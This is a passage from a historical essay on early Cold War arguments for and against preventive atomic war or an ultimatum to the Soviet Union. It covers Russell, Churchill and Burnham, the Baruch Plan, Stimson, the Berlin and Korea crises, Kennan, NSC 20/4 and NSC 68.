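Russell told newspapers within days that he had not urged immediate war. Two years later, as Bone records, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted by 28 to 8 to condemn him for calling a preventive war desirable. In 1951 he admitted he had once thought that threats might induce the Russians to accept atomic control. But in 1953 he said Communists had invented the story that he had supported "a preventive atom war".

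The Saturday Review published the Marseille letter in 1954. Russell said afterwards that he had entirely forgotten his earlier view, though he had described it in print three years before. In a BBC interview in 1959 he said it was "entirely true" that he had favoured preventive war if Moscow kept refusing the American plan, and that he did not repent of it. He also said he had been prepared to fight if the threat failed, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". In a passage reproduced in The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter*, he wrote that his aim had always been to prevent a war in which both sides could cause worldwide disaster.

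Perkins tries to reconcile all this by distinguishing three versions of the proposal. The first is unconditional war, which he says Russell never advocated. The second is to threaten war unless Moscow accepts controls, believing that it probably will. This was Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947. The third is to make the same threat believing that Moscow will probably refuse, and Perkins finds this version only in the letter to Marseille. He thinks the expected Soviet response matters morally, since someone who expects the threat to work does not expect to cause a war. On his account, most of Russell's denials were true, because Russell was denying that he had called for unconditional war. Perkins considers the later confessions inaccurate, perhaps because Russell was embarrassed by the letter and wanted to make it look milder.

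In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz rejects the term "preventive war". He argues that Russell made a conditional threat in order to prevent war, and compares him to a police officer who warns a suspect of the death penalty to obtain a confession. Unlike a prosecutor who demands the penalty after the verdict, the officer does not want it carried out. Blitz contrasts Russell with von Neumann, who set no condition the Soviets could meet when he spoke of bombing today rather than tomorrow. Blitz does not think the justification of Russell's threat depends on how likely it was to work.

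Lackey (1996) attacked the distinction Perkins relied on between conditional and unconditional war. By Blitz's account, Lackey held that even a speaker who states no conditions has some in mind. He had earlier argued that an ultimatum demanding the surrender of national sovereignty hardly differed from a call for war. Perkins answered that Russell asked Moscow to give up only its supposed right to arm and make war, and would have let it keep socialism.

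Part of this dispute is about words, as Perkins acknowledged when he replied to Blitz that he did not mind what people called the policy as long as they described it correctly. Still, a war to forestall the Soviet bomb would have been preventive even if it began after a Soviet refusal. Russell advocated threatening such a war, and accepted the war itself if the threat failed. Blitz shows that war was not Russell's aim, but he defines advocacy so narrowly that almost no one who attached terms to an attack would count as advocating it.

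The letter to Marseille is important because it shows that Russell privately still supported the threat after he stopped expecting Moscow to yield. He had decided that the war would be worth fighting. An ultimatum is credible when the person making it is willing to fight, but that willingness also brings it closest to a plan to attack.

### Churchill and Burnham

Churchill was leader of the opposition from 1945 to 1951, so he had no power to order the showdown he urged. In public he spoke of diplomacy. He told the House of Commons in January 1948 that the best chance of preventing war was to "bring matters to a head" with the Soviet government and reach a settlement before it was too late. At the Conservative conference in Llandudno that October, during the Berlin blockade, he argued that the Western nations were more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if they made their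 demands before the Russians also had atomic power.

Churchill was blunter in private. Lewis Douglas, the American ambassador in London, reported to Washington in April 1948 that Churchill wanted to tell the Soviets to leave Berlin and eastern Germany and withdraw to the Polish frontier, or "we will raze their cities". Churchill believed they would yield. According to an FBI memorandum of 1947, he had urged Senator Styles Bridges to press Truman for an atomic strike on the Kremlin. Douglas's report is the better evidence because Churchill spoke to him directly, while the FBI memorandum is a second-hand account.

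Churchill held the same policy in public and in private, but he stated the threat only in private. He did not explain how to persuade a country that had just fought a long war to destroy Soviet cities over the occupation of eastern Germany. His view of atomic war changed once London was at risk. In March 1954, as prime minister again, he wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest hydrogen bombs would obliterate several million people in London.

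James Burnham, an American philosopher and former Trotskyist, made a more systematic argument in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He believed that a third world war had already begun, with a Communist-led mutiny in the Greek forces in Egypt in April 1944. He thought atomic weapons were too dangerous for more than one power to hold, and that only the United States or the Soviet Union could hold the monopoly. He concluded that the real alternative to a Communist world empire was an American one. Burnham wanted the United States to keep control of the weapons and take the political offensive, and to be ready to back its demands with force.

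Russell wanted American power to create an authority that would eventually take over the bombs, but Burnham had no plan to give up the monopoly. A Soviet leader had less reason to accept Burnham's terms, which offered him a permanent place beneath the United States, than Russell's, which at least let him hope to share in the new order. Burnham also claimed that the war had already started, which made the question of who would start it seem unimportant. Symington's similar claim had the same effect a few years later.

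### The Baruch Plan and punishment without a veto

The American government attached no threat of war to the plan that Russell wanted to enforce. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own and control the dangerous stages of atomic production and have the right to inspect every country. Baruch added a demand for "condign punishments" for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

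Some people saw Baruch's rules as a lawful way to achieve the aims of an ultimatum. The United Nations charter let the Soviet Union veto any action against itself, but under Baruch's rules a majority could order its punishment, and for years only the United States would have atomic weapons with which to carry it out. In a House of Lords debate on 30 April 1947 (Hansard, 1947), the Archbishop of York supposed that the new authority would hold enough bombs to "deter and overawe any possible aggressor". Another speaker wanted punishment to be automatic if possible, since there would always be some excuse for waiting.

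Automatic punishment would make the threat more credible, because it removes the point at which a government might back down. But some country would still have to carry out the bombing. If the United States did not want to fight over a hidden uranium plant, a UN vote would not make the war any less destructive.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, resisted any weakening of the veto from the start, as The Spectator (1946) reported that June. In March 1947 he accepted inspection in principle but made three objections, which the archbishop summarised for the Lords. Gromyko wanted a convention banning atomic weapons to come first, inspectors to have only limited access to industries outside atomic energy, and the Security Council, with its veto, to decide on any punishment. The archbishop thought the limit on inspection was the most serious problem, because a country could open its declared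 atomic plants to inspectors while building bombs in a remote factory under another name.

One member of the Commons argued in Hansard's *Atomic Energy Commission* that the two sides differed over timing more than content. According to the Spectator's *Action for Atomic Control* (1947), the Americans demanded control today and disclosure tomorrow, while the Russians demanded disclosure today and control "some time". Timing was a large part of the dispute because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The American order would have opened Soviet territory to inspection while the United States still had its bombs, and the Soviet order would have removed the bombs before anyone could check for new ones. The talks had reached deadlock by May 1948, as Hansard's *Atomic Energy International Control* records, and Washington issued no ultimatum.

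### Stimson's early objection

Henry Stimson, the secretary of war who had overseen the making of the bomb, gave the best argument against bargaining with it. At Potsdam in July 1945, he and Truman had discussed whether the United States could safely share the bomb with Russia while Russia remained a police state. By September he had concluded that the United States could not use the bomb to press the Soviets into internal change, because they would resent the demand and become less likely to do what Americans wanted.

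In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) applied similar reasoning to diplomacy in general. He warned that if Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Soviet suspicion would grow and Moscow would work harder to build its own bomb. He thought it mattered less whether the Soviet Union took four years or twenty to build one than whether it was a willing partner when it did. He accepted the risk that an approach based on trust might help Moscow get the bomb a little sooner.

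He proposed that Washington, after consulting the British, take an offer directly to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also lock away the bombs it had, provided that none of the three would ever use one without the consent of the others. He thought the Soviets would not take a large conference seriously and advised against taking the plan to one first, but Baruch did nearly the opposite nine months later.

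Stimson thought the bomb had diplomatic value, and he called the fact that the United States had produced it "a most potent lever" for getting his proposals accepted. He distinguished between an offer that carried weight because of American strength and a threat that used that strength to extract concessions. His case is weakest in its claim that trust makes men trustworthy, since Stalin might have accepted the offer and continued his bomb program in secret. The memorandum contains no inspection scheme to prevent that.

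In a 1947 article that Blitz quotes, George Kennan warned that, regardless of trust, threats could leave the Soviet government unable to yield for reasons of prestige, even when common sense favoured yielding. He wanted demands that Moscow could meet without humiliation. Blitz notes that Russell never publicly answered this argument, and considers it a weakness in his policy.

### London, 1945

The Council of Foreign Ministers, which was to settle the peace terms, opened in London on the day Stimson signed his memorandum. The Americans hoped that the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable. The historian Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, finds that it instead led the Soviet delegation to take a tough line, because Stalin feared that any sign of weakness would invite more pressure.

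Stalin's own words support this reading. In a message to Vyacheslav Molotov and other senior colleagues on 9 December 1945, he described his policy as one of "tenacity and steadfastness". He had already decided to end the American monopoly, and on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, had signed the decree that turned the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme under Lavrentiy Beria. Holloway reports that Stalin thought the bombing of Japan was aimed partly at the Soviet Union, to deprive it of gains in the Far East and give Washington the upper hand in the settlement.

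Stimson had predicted both the suspicion and the faster work on a bomb. His proposal was not fully tested, because Stalin ordered the crash programme before any American had made the kind of offer Stimson recommended. The London meeting also only partly tested Russell's proposal, because nobody there told Molotov to agree or face atomic attack.

### Berlin, 1948–1949

In July 1948, soon after the Soviet blockade of West Berlin began, Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to Europe. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in those years. The press described the flight as a training mission, but many people understood it as a display of resolve.

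The aircraft could not have carried out an atomic attack. Dingman (1988), in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, counts two squadrons and agrees with Holloway that neither had been modified to carry atomic bombs. Truman also refused the Pentagon's request for custody of the weapons, and his diplomats avoided tactics that might leave Moscow without a face-saving way out. He therefore hinted at an atomic threat but was careful not to make one.

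NSC 30, the paper on atomic warfare that the National Security Council adopted that September, was secret and contained no demand or deadline, so it could not have pressured Stalin to reopen the roads to Berlin.

Stalin kept the blockade going for about ten months after the bombers left for Europe. He may have known that they carried no atomic bombs and ignored a bluff, or he may have defied what looked like an atomic threat while he had no bomb of his own. Either way, the bombers did not produce a quick concession. The Western airlift better explains why the blockade failed, because it kept West Berlin supplied and so denied Stalin the result he wanted, whatever he believed about American intentions.

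Even so, Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the airlift's transports. This fits Holloway's view that the bomb made Stalin cautious as well as stubborn, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war three years after the last one. Dingman finds that in the summer of 1948 American leaders doubted that the bombers had contributed directly to settling the crisis. They became more convinced that the bombers had helped as the details faded, and by 1950 they remembered Berlin as a success to repeat.

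### Korea, 1950–1953

The Korean War began after the Soviet atomic test, so it is evidence of what threats could do when the United States had atomic superiority but no longer a monopoly. That superiority was very large. According to Dingman, the United States had nearly 300 bombs in June 1950 and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. The Soviet records that Holloway uses show that the Soviet Union did not produce enough plutonium for its third bomb until the end of December 1949.

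A month later Stalin told Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, he was willing to help him attack the South. The Soviet Politburo had told Kim not to attack in September 1949, almost four weeks after the atomic test. When Kim visited Moscow that spring, Stalin said he had changed his mind because the Communist victory in China had freed the Chinese to pay more attention to Korea. Holloway concludes that the Chinese revolution mattered more to the decision than the Soviet bomb. American atomic superiority did not prevent the invasion, although Washington had never said it would use the bomb to defend South Korea.

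On 7 July 1950 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency suggested asking the United Nations to approve use of the atomic bomb. Truman declined to make such an open threat, although he thought the Soviets were "seventy percent bluffers". Instead he sent bombers to Britain, as he had during the Berlin crisis, but this time they were able to carry atomic weapons. The bombs they took could not explode, because the nuclear cores stayed in the United States. The British cabinet agreed on condition that the two governments made the flight look routine, which somewhat weakened it as a warning.

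At the end of July Truman sent ten more such bombers towards Guam. He may have hoped to deter China from entering the war or from invading Taiwan, but no detailed record of his reasons survives. News of the flight reached the New York Times almost at once, and Dingman thinks Secretary of State Dean Acheson probably leaked it. China did not invade Taiwan, but it moved some of its best troops to the north-east, where they began preparing in August to fight in Korea. The bombers went home before those troops crossed the border. Dingman says it is not certain that Moscow or Beijing even noticed the threat.

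Chinese leaders considered the bomb when they debated whether to enter the war. Those against it feared an atomic attack, while those in favour argued that the alliance with the Soviet Union would deter one. Stalin encouraged Mao by telling him that the United States was not ready for a "big war". This is evidence of what Stalin wanted Mao to believe, but he wanted China to fight and may have been less sure than he sounded.

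Truman seemed to threaten to use atomic weapons on 30 November 1950, when he gave a reporter the impression that General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, might make that decision. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was alarmed and flew to Washington within days for reassurance. There is no sign that the remark influenced the Chinese. The following April, Truman sent complete atomic weapons to Guam, the first to go abroad since 1945, in case the Soviet Union joined the war. He withdrew them in July, after armistice talks had begun.

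The strongest claim for atomic threats is that they helped end the Korean War. Eisenhower's administration hinted in 1953 that it would use the bomb, and the two sides signed an armistice on 27 July. Eisenhower later credited the threat. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told Life in 1956 that he had sent Beijing an "unmistakable warning". Holloway draws on Russian archives to argue that Stalin's death on 5 March was the key event, whatever the hints may have added. Both the death and the hints came before the armistice, so the timing does not settle the question. Dingman calls Dulles's claim "doubly deceptive", partly because it drew attention to six months of Republican policy and away from Democratic attempts over the previous two and a half years.

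### What the cases say about an ultimatum

Holloway concludes that the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise, because compromise might look like submission. An ultimatum would have relied on his caution, but it would also have provoked his fear of looking weak. Even without a threat, the monopoly gave Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe, and led the Soviet Union to strengthen its air defences and prepare its army to push the Western powers off the Continent.

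Dingman is more interested in what American leaders thought they were achieving. He shows that they came to value bombers as a quiet means of deterrence that could impress allies and political opponents as well as enemies. His account gives little support to the idea that the deployments changed Soviet or Chinese plans, and it shows how easily a government can learn the wrong lesson when a crisis ends well.

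Avey (2019), in *Tempting Fate*, asks why states without nuclear weapons so often defy states that have them. He cites a list of sixteen wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, and nineteen between two non-nuclear states. Defiance is therefore common, but these totals do not show that the bomb has no effect, since there are far more pairs of non-nuclear states and nuclear powers tend to have more disputes to fight over. Avey argues that using the bomb also damages the attacker's own interests, for example by offending its allies or destroying what it wanted to win. The weaker side therefore tries to keep its challenge too small to justify that damage.

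The Berlin blockade fits this explanation well. Closing roads and railways hurt the Western powers without threatening their survival, and left them to choose between starting a war and flying in supplies. Avey also expects a non-nuclear state with a powerful army to act with particular restraint, because its opponent would have more reason to use the bomb against it. That agrees with the caution Holloway describes.

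None of these cases tested an ultimatum. Truman never set terms and a deadline, his bombers in 1948 could not carry the weapon, and an explicit threat might have achieved more than a hint. But an ultimatum would also have demanded more. Russell wanted foreign inspectors inside a police state, and Churchill wanted Stalin to give up eastern Germany. Moscow could lift the blockade of Berlin or slow a war in Korea and call it its own choice. It could not have accepted either of those demands before a deadline without visibly submitting to an American threat, which Stalin had been determined since 1945 not to do.

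## The case for containment and a military build-up instead of war

Like their opponents, the officials who won the argument for containment in Washington thought the Soviet Union was hostile, expected it to build a stock of atomic bombs and had little faith in negotiation. But people who wanted war or an ultimatum assumed that every year of waiting helped Moscow. Supporters of containment thought the West could use the time better than the Soviet Union could, and that Stalin was unlikely to start a general war in the meantime. In terms of the preventive calculation, they put p, the chance of a later war, lower than their opponents did, and denied that C_later, the cost of that war, had to keep rising.

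### Kennan's view of Soviet caution

On 22 February 1946, George Kennan, a senior diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington the analysis known as the Long Telegram. The historian C. Ben Wright, in *Mr. "X" and Containment*, quotes its central claim, that Soviet power "does not take unnecessary risks" and usually withdraws when it meets strong resistance. Kennan contrasted Soviet leaders with the Nazis, who had followed fixed plans and gambled on them. This was his answer to Russell and Churchill's analogy with the 1930s.

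Within weeks, a crisis in Iran seemed to prove Kennan right. Soviet troops stayed in Iran after 2 March 1946, the date by which all the wartime allies had agreed to leave. The United States protested, supported Iran at the United Nations and sent the battleship Missouri to the eastern Mediterranean. Truman told the diplomat Averell Harriman that the United States and the Soviet Union might end up at war. On 25 March Kennan reported that Moscow had agreed to withdraw within six weeks. Wright counts this as the first success of containment, though Stalin's retreat from Iran was only weak evidence of what he would do over Germany, where he had much more to lose.

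Kennan also doubted that time favored the Soviet Union. He expected it to have trouble ruling the peoples it had taken over in Eastern Europe, and he thought the transfer of power after Stalin might destabilize the whole state. In December 1946 he speculated that Soviet power had already passed its peak. He did not think such a decline would lead Soviet leaders to provoke a war with a stronger opponent, although a declining state has a reason to fight before it weakens further.

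George Kennan published his case for containment in Foreign Affairs in July 1947, under the pseudonym "X". By then he was the first director of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, which drafted long-range policy. The columnist Walter Lippmann replied that containment would surrender the initiative to Moscow and commit the United States indefinitely to military holding actions around the Soviet border. Like the advocates of preventive war, Lippmann objected to the burden of living beside an armed rival year after year, though he was not asking for such a war.

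Kennan later described containment as a political answer to a political threat. Wright finds that hard to reconcile with what Kennan said at the time. In September 1946 Kennan told the National War College that economic, diplomatic and psychological pressure would be enough, as long as the United States kept "a preponderance of strength". In January 1947 he listed what this required, including American air superiority and a continued monopoly on atomic weapons. But the United States could not keep the monopoly, and after August 1949 it had to pursue containment without it.

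In a lecture at the Air War College in April 1947, Kennan said he would consider preventive war if German technical skill were combined with Russian resources, or if Soviet war-making potential grew considerably faster than America's. He guessed that "probably ten good hits with atomic bombs" could practically cripple Soviet war-making without great loss of life. The military's own bombing studies soon produced a much less optimistic estimate. Kennan wanted to exhaust the possibilities of containment first, and he thought there was a good chance of a peaceful solution.

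The lecture shows that Kennan accepted the reasoning behind preventive war but disagreed with its advocates about the facts. He thought war was unlikely and that the balance was not moving against the United States, and he named the developments that would change his mind. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 did not quite qualify, because his condition concerned the growth of a whole war economy, not the possession of one weapon.

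Kennan still held his view of Soviet intentions as ambassador in Moscow in 1952. In *Foreign Service Dispatch 116* (1952), he wrote that Soviet leaders had come out of the Second World War with no desire for another major war "for a long, long time to come". The war had exhausted the country and set back its industrial plans by about a decade. The Soviet records that Holloway used support Kennan's view that Stalin was anxious to avoid a general war. They also show that Stalin approved the invasion of South Korea, so his caution did not extend to wars he thought others could fight for him.

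### NSC 20/4 and the claim that time could help the West

In 1948 Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked for a comprehensive statement of policy towards the Soviet Union. The introduction to the National Security Council's *NSC 20/1* (1948) explains that he thought the government could not decide logically how to divide its resources without one. On 24 November, during the Berlin blockade, Truman approved the National Security Council's *NSC 20/4* (1948) as that statement.

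The council accepted estimates that the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. It expected the Soviet Union to be capable of serious air attacks on the United States with atomic, biological and chemical weapons by 1955 at the latest. But it warned in a footnote that these estimates described what Soviet forces could do, not what Soviet leaders intended. It judged that Moscow was probably not planning any deliberate attack that would involve the United States.

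The council thought that war, if it came, would probably grow out of a clash between troops in contact with each other or a miscalculation by either side. The United States could therefore make war less likely without attacking anyone, by making clear what it would fight for and so reducing the chance of a miscalculation. Advocates of preventive war who treat war as inevitable assume instead that its probability is fixed.

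The council also rejected the idea that the balance had to shift towards Moscow. It expected Soviet capabilities to grow relative to those of the West unless other developments offset them, such as the success of Marshall Plan aid for European recovery, the growth of a West European defence pact, stronger Western forces, and quarrels inside the Soviet bloc. Washington could influence most of these developments. Yugoslavia's Communist leader, Tito, had already broken with Moscow that year. The council believed that the Soviet political offensive in Western Europe had failed and that Soviet policy now had largely defensive motives.

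The United States aimed to make Soviet power retreat gradually from Eastern Europe and to fundamentally change Soviet conduct, by "methods short of war". The National Security Council wanted enough military readiness to deter an attack, at a level the country could sustain for as long as necessary. It considered both too much and too little spending on arms dangerous, because either could weaken the country from within.

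NSC 20/4 conceded part of the case for acting early. The council feared that Soviet political warfare might defeat the United States without a war, or force it into one "under dangerously unfavorable conditions". Churchill wanted a showdown for a similar reason. The council instead proposed to prevent those conditions from arising, which would work only if Congress and the allies paid for the necessary strength.

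### Truman's stated reasons

Truman publicly answered the advocates of preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, a week after Matthews's speech in Boston and on the day the Air Force suspended Anderson. In the seventh of eight points about American aims, he said that Americans "do not believe in aggressive or preventive war", which he called "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries" (Truman Library, 1950).

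This argument is about what kind of country the United States should be and does not depend on how many bombs either side had. Truman added the practical argument that, although Communist leaders might not believe in peace, a strong and united group of free countries could discourage them from new aggression. He announced plans to increase the armed forces from about 1.5 million people to nearly 3 million.

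Truman also drew on the 1930s in a speech, saying that the appeasement of dictators was "the sure road to world war" and concluding that the United Nations had to resist the North Korean invasion. Unlike Russell and Churchill's version of this lesson, Truman's required the democracies to resist an attack but not to move first. He added that the United States did not want the fighting in Korea to become a general war. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech says that he promised neither appeasement nor preventive war.

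In *Years of Trial and Hope* (1956), the second volume of his memoirs, Truman wrote that he had always opposed even the thought of a preventive war: "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Taken literally, this is too sweeping, since a successful attack might have prevented a Soviet arsenal, but it expresses a consistent position. In 1950 Truman had reasons to reject preventive war in public whatever he privately thought, because he was speaking to nervous allies and trying to keep China out of Korea. His conduct is better evidence of his views than his public statements. He kept to the policy in the winter of 1950–51, after China had entered the war and driven American troops back, when he had both a grievance and a large atomic advantage.

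### How NSC 68 answered the case for war

On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered a review of American objectives and war plans in light of the Soviet bomb. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, led the small team that wrote it between February and April. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he was more worried than Kennan. In a study that February he argued that Soviet leaders had become more willing to take risks, which made an accidental war more likely, although they were not plotting a surprise attack. The biography notes that it is not entirely clear what signs of greater risk-taking he had in mind.

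The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, drafted by Nitze's team, considered four courses for the United States: continuing current policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and building up the strength of the non-Communist world much faster. Its section on war, "The Third Course—War", is only a few paragraphs long, but it is the government's most careful reply to advocates of preventive war.

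NSC 68 began its case against preventive war by calling the idea "generally unacceptable to Americans". It defined preventive war as any military attack not provoked by an attack on the United States or its allies. This definition is wider than the usual one because it also covers a pre-emptive strike against an enemy that is about to attack.

NSC 68 then summarised the case for war. Advocates of war said that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that free countries could probably mobilise their resources only in the crisis of a war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history". The United States had reached full mobilisation only after Pearl Harbor. The paper replied that the free world had to prove the argument wrong, which it could do by mobilising in peacetime. The build-up it recommended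 was therefore also a response to this argument.

NSC 68 argued that a preventive attack made sense only if the United States could strike hard enough to gain a decisive advantage in a long war, or perhaps to win quickly. But American offensive power was limited to atomic weapons. The paper estimated that bombing alone would not make Moscow capitulate, and that the Soviet army could still occupy most or all of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would destroy the free institutions of Western Europe, the region containment was supposed to protect, and cripple its ability to recover.

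NSC 68 argued that a surprise attack would also harm the United States itself. Most Americans would probably support the war once it had begun, but the shock of responsibility for the attack would be "morally corrosive". Many would doubt that the war was just, or that their leaders had honestly tried every route to a settlement. These doubts would be more common abroad, above all in Western Europe, and a Soviet occupation there would spread them further because Moscow would kill the articulate opponents of Communism. A satisfactory international order would be hard to build after such a war, and a military victory would bring the United States hardly any closer to winning the ideological conflict.

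These objections differ in how well they would survive an increase in American strength.

| Objection in NSC 68 | Would more American strength answer it? |
|---|---|
| Bombing would not make Moscow capitulate | Possibly, with enough bombs and accurate intelligence |
| The Soviet army would overrun Western Europe | Partly, with large Western ground forces already in place |
| A surprise attack would be morally corrosive | No |
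| Victory would not lead to a workable order | Only so far as a shorter war did less damage |

Nitze's team wrote that the moral and political considerations were "no less weighty because they are imponderable", and that these ruled out an attack. An officer who wanted war could have accepted the military objections in 1950 and raised the subject again in 1953, when the arsenal would be larger, but on the team's reasoning a better war plan would not have been enough.

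They allowed one exception, for an American attack that was "demonstrably" a counter-attack against a blow that was on its way or about to be delivered. They wanted American forces alert enough to hit back with full weight as soon as an attack came and, "if possible, before the Soviet blow is actually delivered". This permits pre-emption and resembles the less radical part of the Crossroads report, but it omits the board's suggestion that stockpiling uranium might be enough to justify an attack. Proof would be difficult to obtain in time, and the paper offers no test for deciding when a Soviet attack was about to begin.

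NSC 68 returns to preventive war in its discussion of isolation. Nitze's team expected that if the United States withdrew from Europe and Asia, the Soviet Union would dominate both, perhaps without fighting. Many Americans might then support a surprise attack in a desperate attempt to restore the balance of power. Even if the attack succeeded, the United States would face the "appalling" task of creating order in countries that had spent years under Soviet occupation. The team thought that a country that neglected its defences now might be tempted into preventive war later, under worse conditions.

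The paper says much less about ultimatums. It states as a fact that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force Moscow into agreements, but does not explain why.

### The build-up and the year 1954

Nitze's team recommended a rapid increase in the military, economic and political strength of the United States and its allies. The immediate purpose was to deal with 1954, the year they considered most dangerous. They hoped that with prompt action the danger date would be, "so to speak, pushed into the future".

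The build-up could increase the number of bombs Moscow would need for a crippling attack, though it could not slow the Soviet bomb programme. In the earlier invented example, where 100 bombs on target cripple a country and half of all bombs get through, Moscow would need 200. If better air defences let only a quarter through, it would need 400. At 100 new bombs a year, a Soviet force due to reach 200 bombs in 1954 would not reach 400 until 1956. Larger forces would also help the United States survive a first blow and keep fighting, which would make an attack less attractive. Moscow could undo these gains by building bombs faster or making each one more powerful.

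The extra years were useful only if something changed during them. Nitze's team expected Soviet leaders to adjust to a stronger West, first by relaxing their pressure and then by gradually withdrawing, until the Soviet system began to change. They wanted to speed up this process with propaganda and covert support for unrest in selected satellite countries. Kennan had also hoped for internal change, but Nitze's programme was more aggressive and much more military.

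NSC 68 based its confidence that time could favour the United States on the size of the two economies. It put Soviet output in 1949 at about $65 billion, of which 14 per cent went to the military, and American output at $255 billion, of which 6 per cent did. Military spending was therefore roughly $9 billion against $15 billion. In an emergency each country could devote about half of its output to defence, investment and related purposes, or about $33 billion for the Soviet Union and $128 billion for the United States. These figures overstate the American advantage, because the Soviet Union got more fighting power for each dollar. Even so, the advantage would shrink only if the United States chose not to use its resources. NSC 68 pointed out that American consumers had become about a fifth better off between 1939 and 1944, during the largest mobilisation in the country's history.

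NSC 68 warned that the build-up could itself raise the risk of war while it was under way, and that this risk would grow the longer the country delayed. Several consultants whom Nitze invited to discuss the paper, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, raised versions of what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to a rival and lead the rival to arm too. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze was not persuaded. He believed that Soviet risk-taking had begun when the United States disarmed in 1945.

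Both superpowers armed, and Ojserkis, in *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, dates a Soviet build-up to the same two years as the American one, 1950 and 1951. Charles Bohlen, one of the State Department's experts on the Soviet Union, later complained that his government had read too much into Communist aims. He wrote that, as a result, the United States had about 450 bases in 36 countries by 1955.

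Truman did not adopt the programme when he received it in April 1950. Louis Johnson, who had replaced Forrestal as secretary of defense, had promised to keep spending down. At a meeting about the draft in March, he refused to listen to its conclusions and stormed out. Nitze privately thought the country needed to spend about $50 billion a year on security, but he left the figure out because other departments would not have agreed to it. Ojserkis finds that in May Truman sent Congress the lowest proposed military budget since the war and asked whether it could be cut by another half a billion dollars.

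The invasion of South Korea changed Truman's mind about a military build-up. Ojserkis places the crucial decisions between 25 June and 19 September 1950, and argues that Truman himself made them, mainly because he now feared a Soviet attack in central Europe. Military budgets nearly tripled within two years. In January 1953 Truman told a journalist that without Korea the United States would have "completely disarmed", as it had after the First World War, and that Stalin could then have taken the European nations one by one. He was exaggerating, but his budget of May 1950 suggests that he had not been about to carry out NSC 68. For most of the monopoly, then, the alternative to preventive war was a small army and a stock of atomic bombs, and the large build-up came only afterwards.

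### The hydrogen bomb decision

On the day he ordered the review that became NSC 68, Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been pressing for it since the announcement of the Soviet atomic test. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the weapon was probably feasible and that Soviet scientists were capable of making one. He thought they had probably known the principle for years and might be well on the way to a weapon. He warned that if the United States renounced the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union might become the only country to have one.

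Some of Strauss's colleagues wanted Truman to announce that the United States would not develop the hydrogen bomb for the time being. Strauss replied that Moscow would not believe the announcement. He also warned that if the United States reversed the decision during a crisis, Moscow might take the reversal as a sign that the Americans meant to attack. He acknowledged that the hydrogen bomb was horrible, but thought the atomic bomb and war in general were too.

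Strauss mainly wanted the United States to avoid falling behind. He wanted it to be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", which meant equality rather than a longer lead. Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb could still prolong the American advantage, because if both countries were going to build the weapon, the one that started earlier would probably have it first. The American and Soviet tests were only nine months apart. This supports Strauss's claim that Moscow could make such a weapon, but it does not show what Stalin would have done if Truman had held back.

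The prospect of a Soviet hydrogen bomb also weakened the case for the fourth course, a military build-up, because such a bomb would undo much of the benefit of better air defences. Nitze hoped to postpone the year of danger, but whether that was possible depended partly on how soon the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb.

Nitze himself was cautious about using the weapon. Two weeks before Truman's decision, he recommended that the review begin with a presumption in favour of using it only in retaliation for an enemy's use of one. He did not want it in order to start a war. The directive for the review, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* reproduces, treated the weapon's use and its development as separate questions. It also predicted that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to build a stockpile.

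### Trachtenberg and the "wasting asset"

Truman and Nitze presented the build-up as a way to prevent war. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (International Security, winter 1988–89) that American leaders shared the concern with timing of those who advocated preventive war, even though they rejected such a war themselves. He argued that they believed their atomic advantage was running out, and that this belief influenced how much risk they were willing to take. In his account, they avoided a confrontation in 1950 and 1951, when they felt weak, and became bolder once the country had rearmed.

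NSC 68 gives Trachtenberg a good deal of support. It said that if war came in 1950 or soon afterwards, the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow but would otherwise have to fight delaying actions. It also said that when the Soviet Union made a local move, the United States had to either accept the loss or start a war "for which we are not prepared". It even suggested offering to negotiate a general settlement, though none was expected, partly to reduce the danger of war while the build-up began. This is very close to the behaviour he describes.

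NSC 68 also presented military strength as a means of rolling back Soviet power as well as checking it, and described containment as "a policy of calculated and gradual coercion". A government that intended to apply more pressure later had good reason to avoid war until it was ready.

Officials felt this most strongly after China entered the Korean War. In January 1951 Symington told Truman that, on present trends, the Soviets would "assume complete command of the world situation" by 1953, if not 1952. Truman kept the war within Korea that year. In 1953, with a much larger arsenal, Eisenhower's administration hinted that it would use atomic weapons to end the war.

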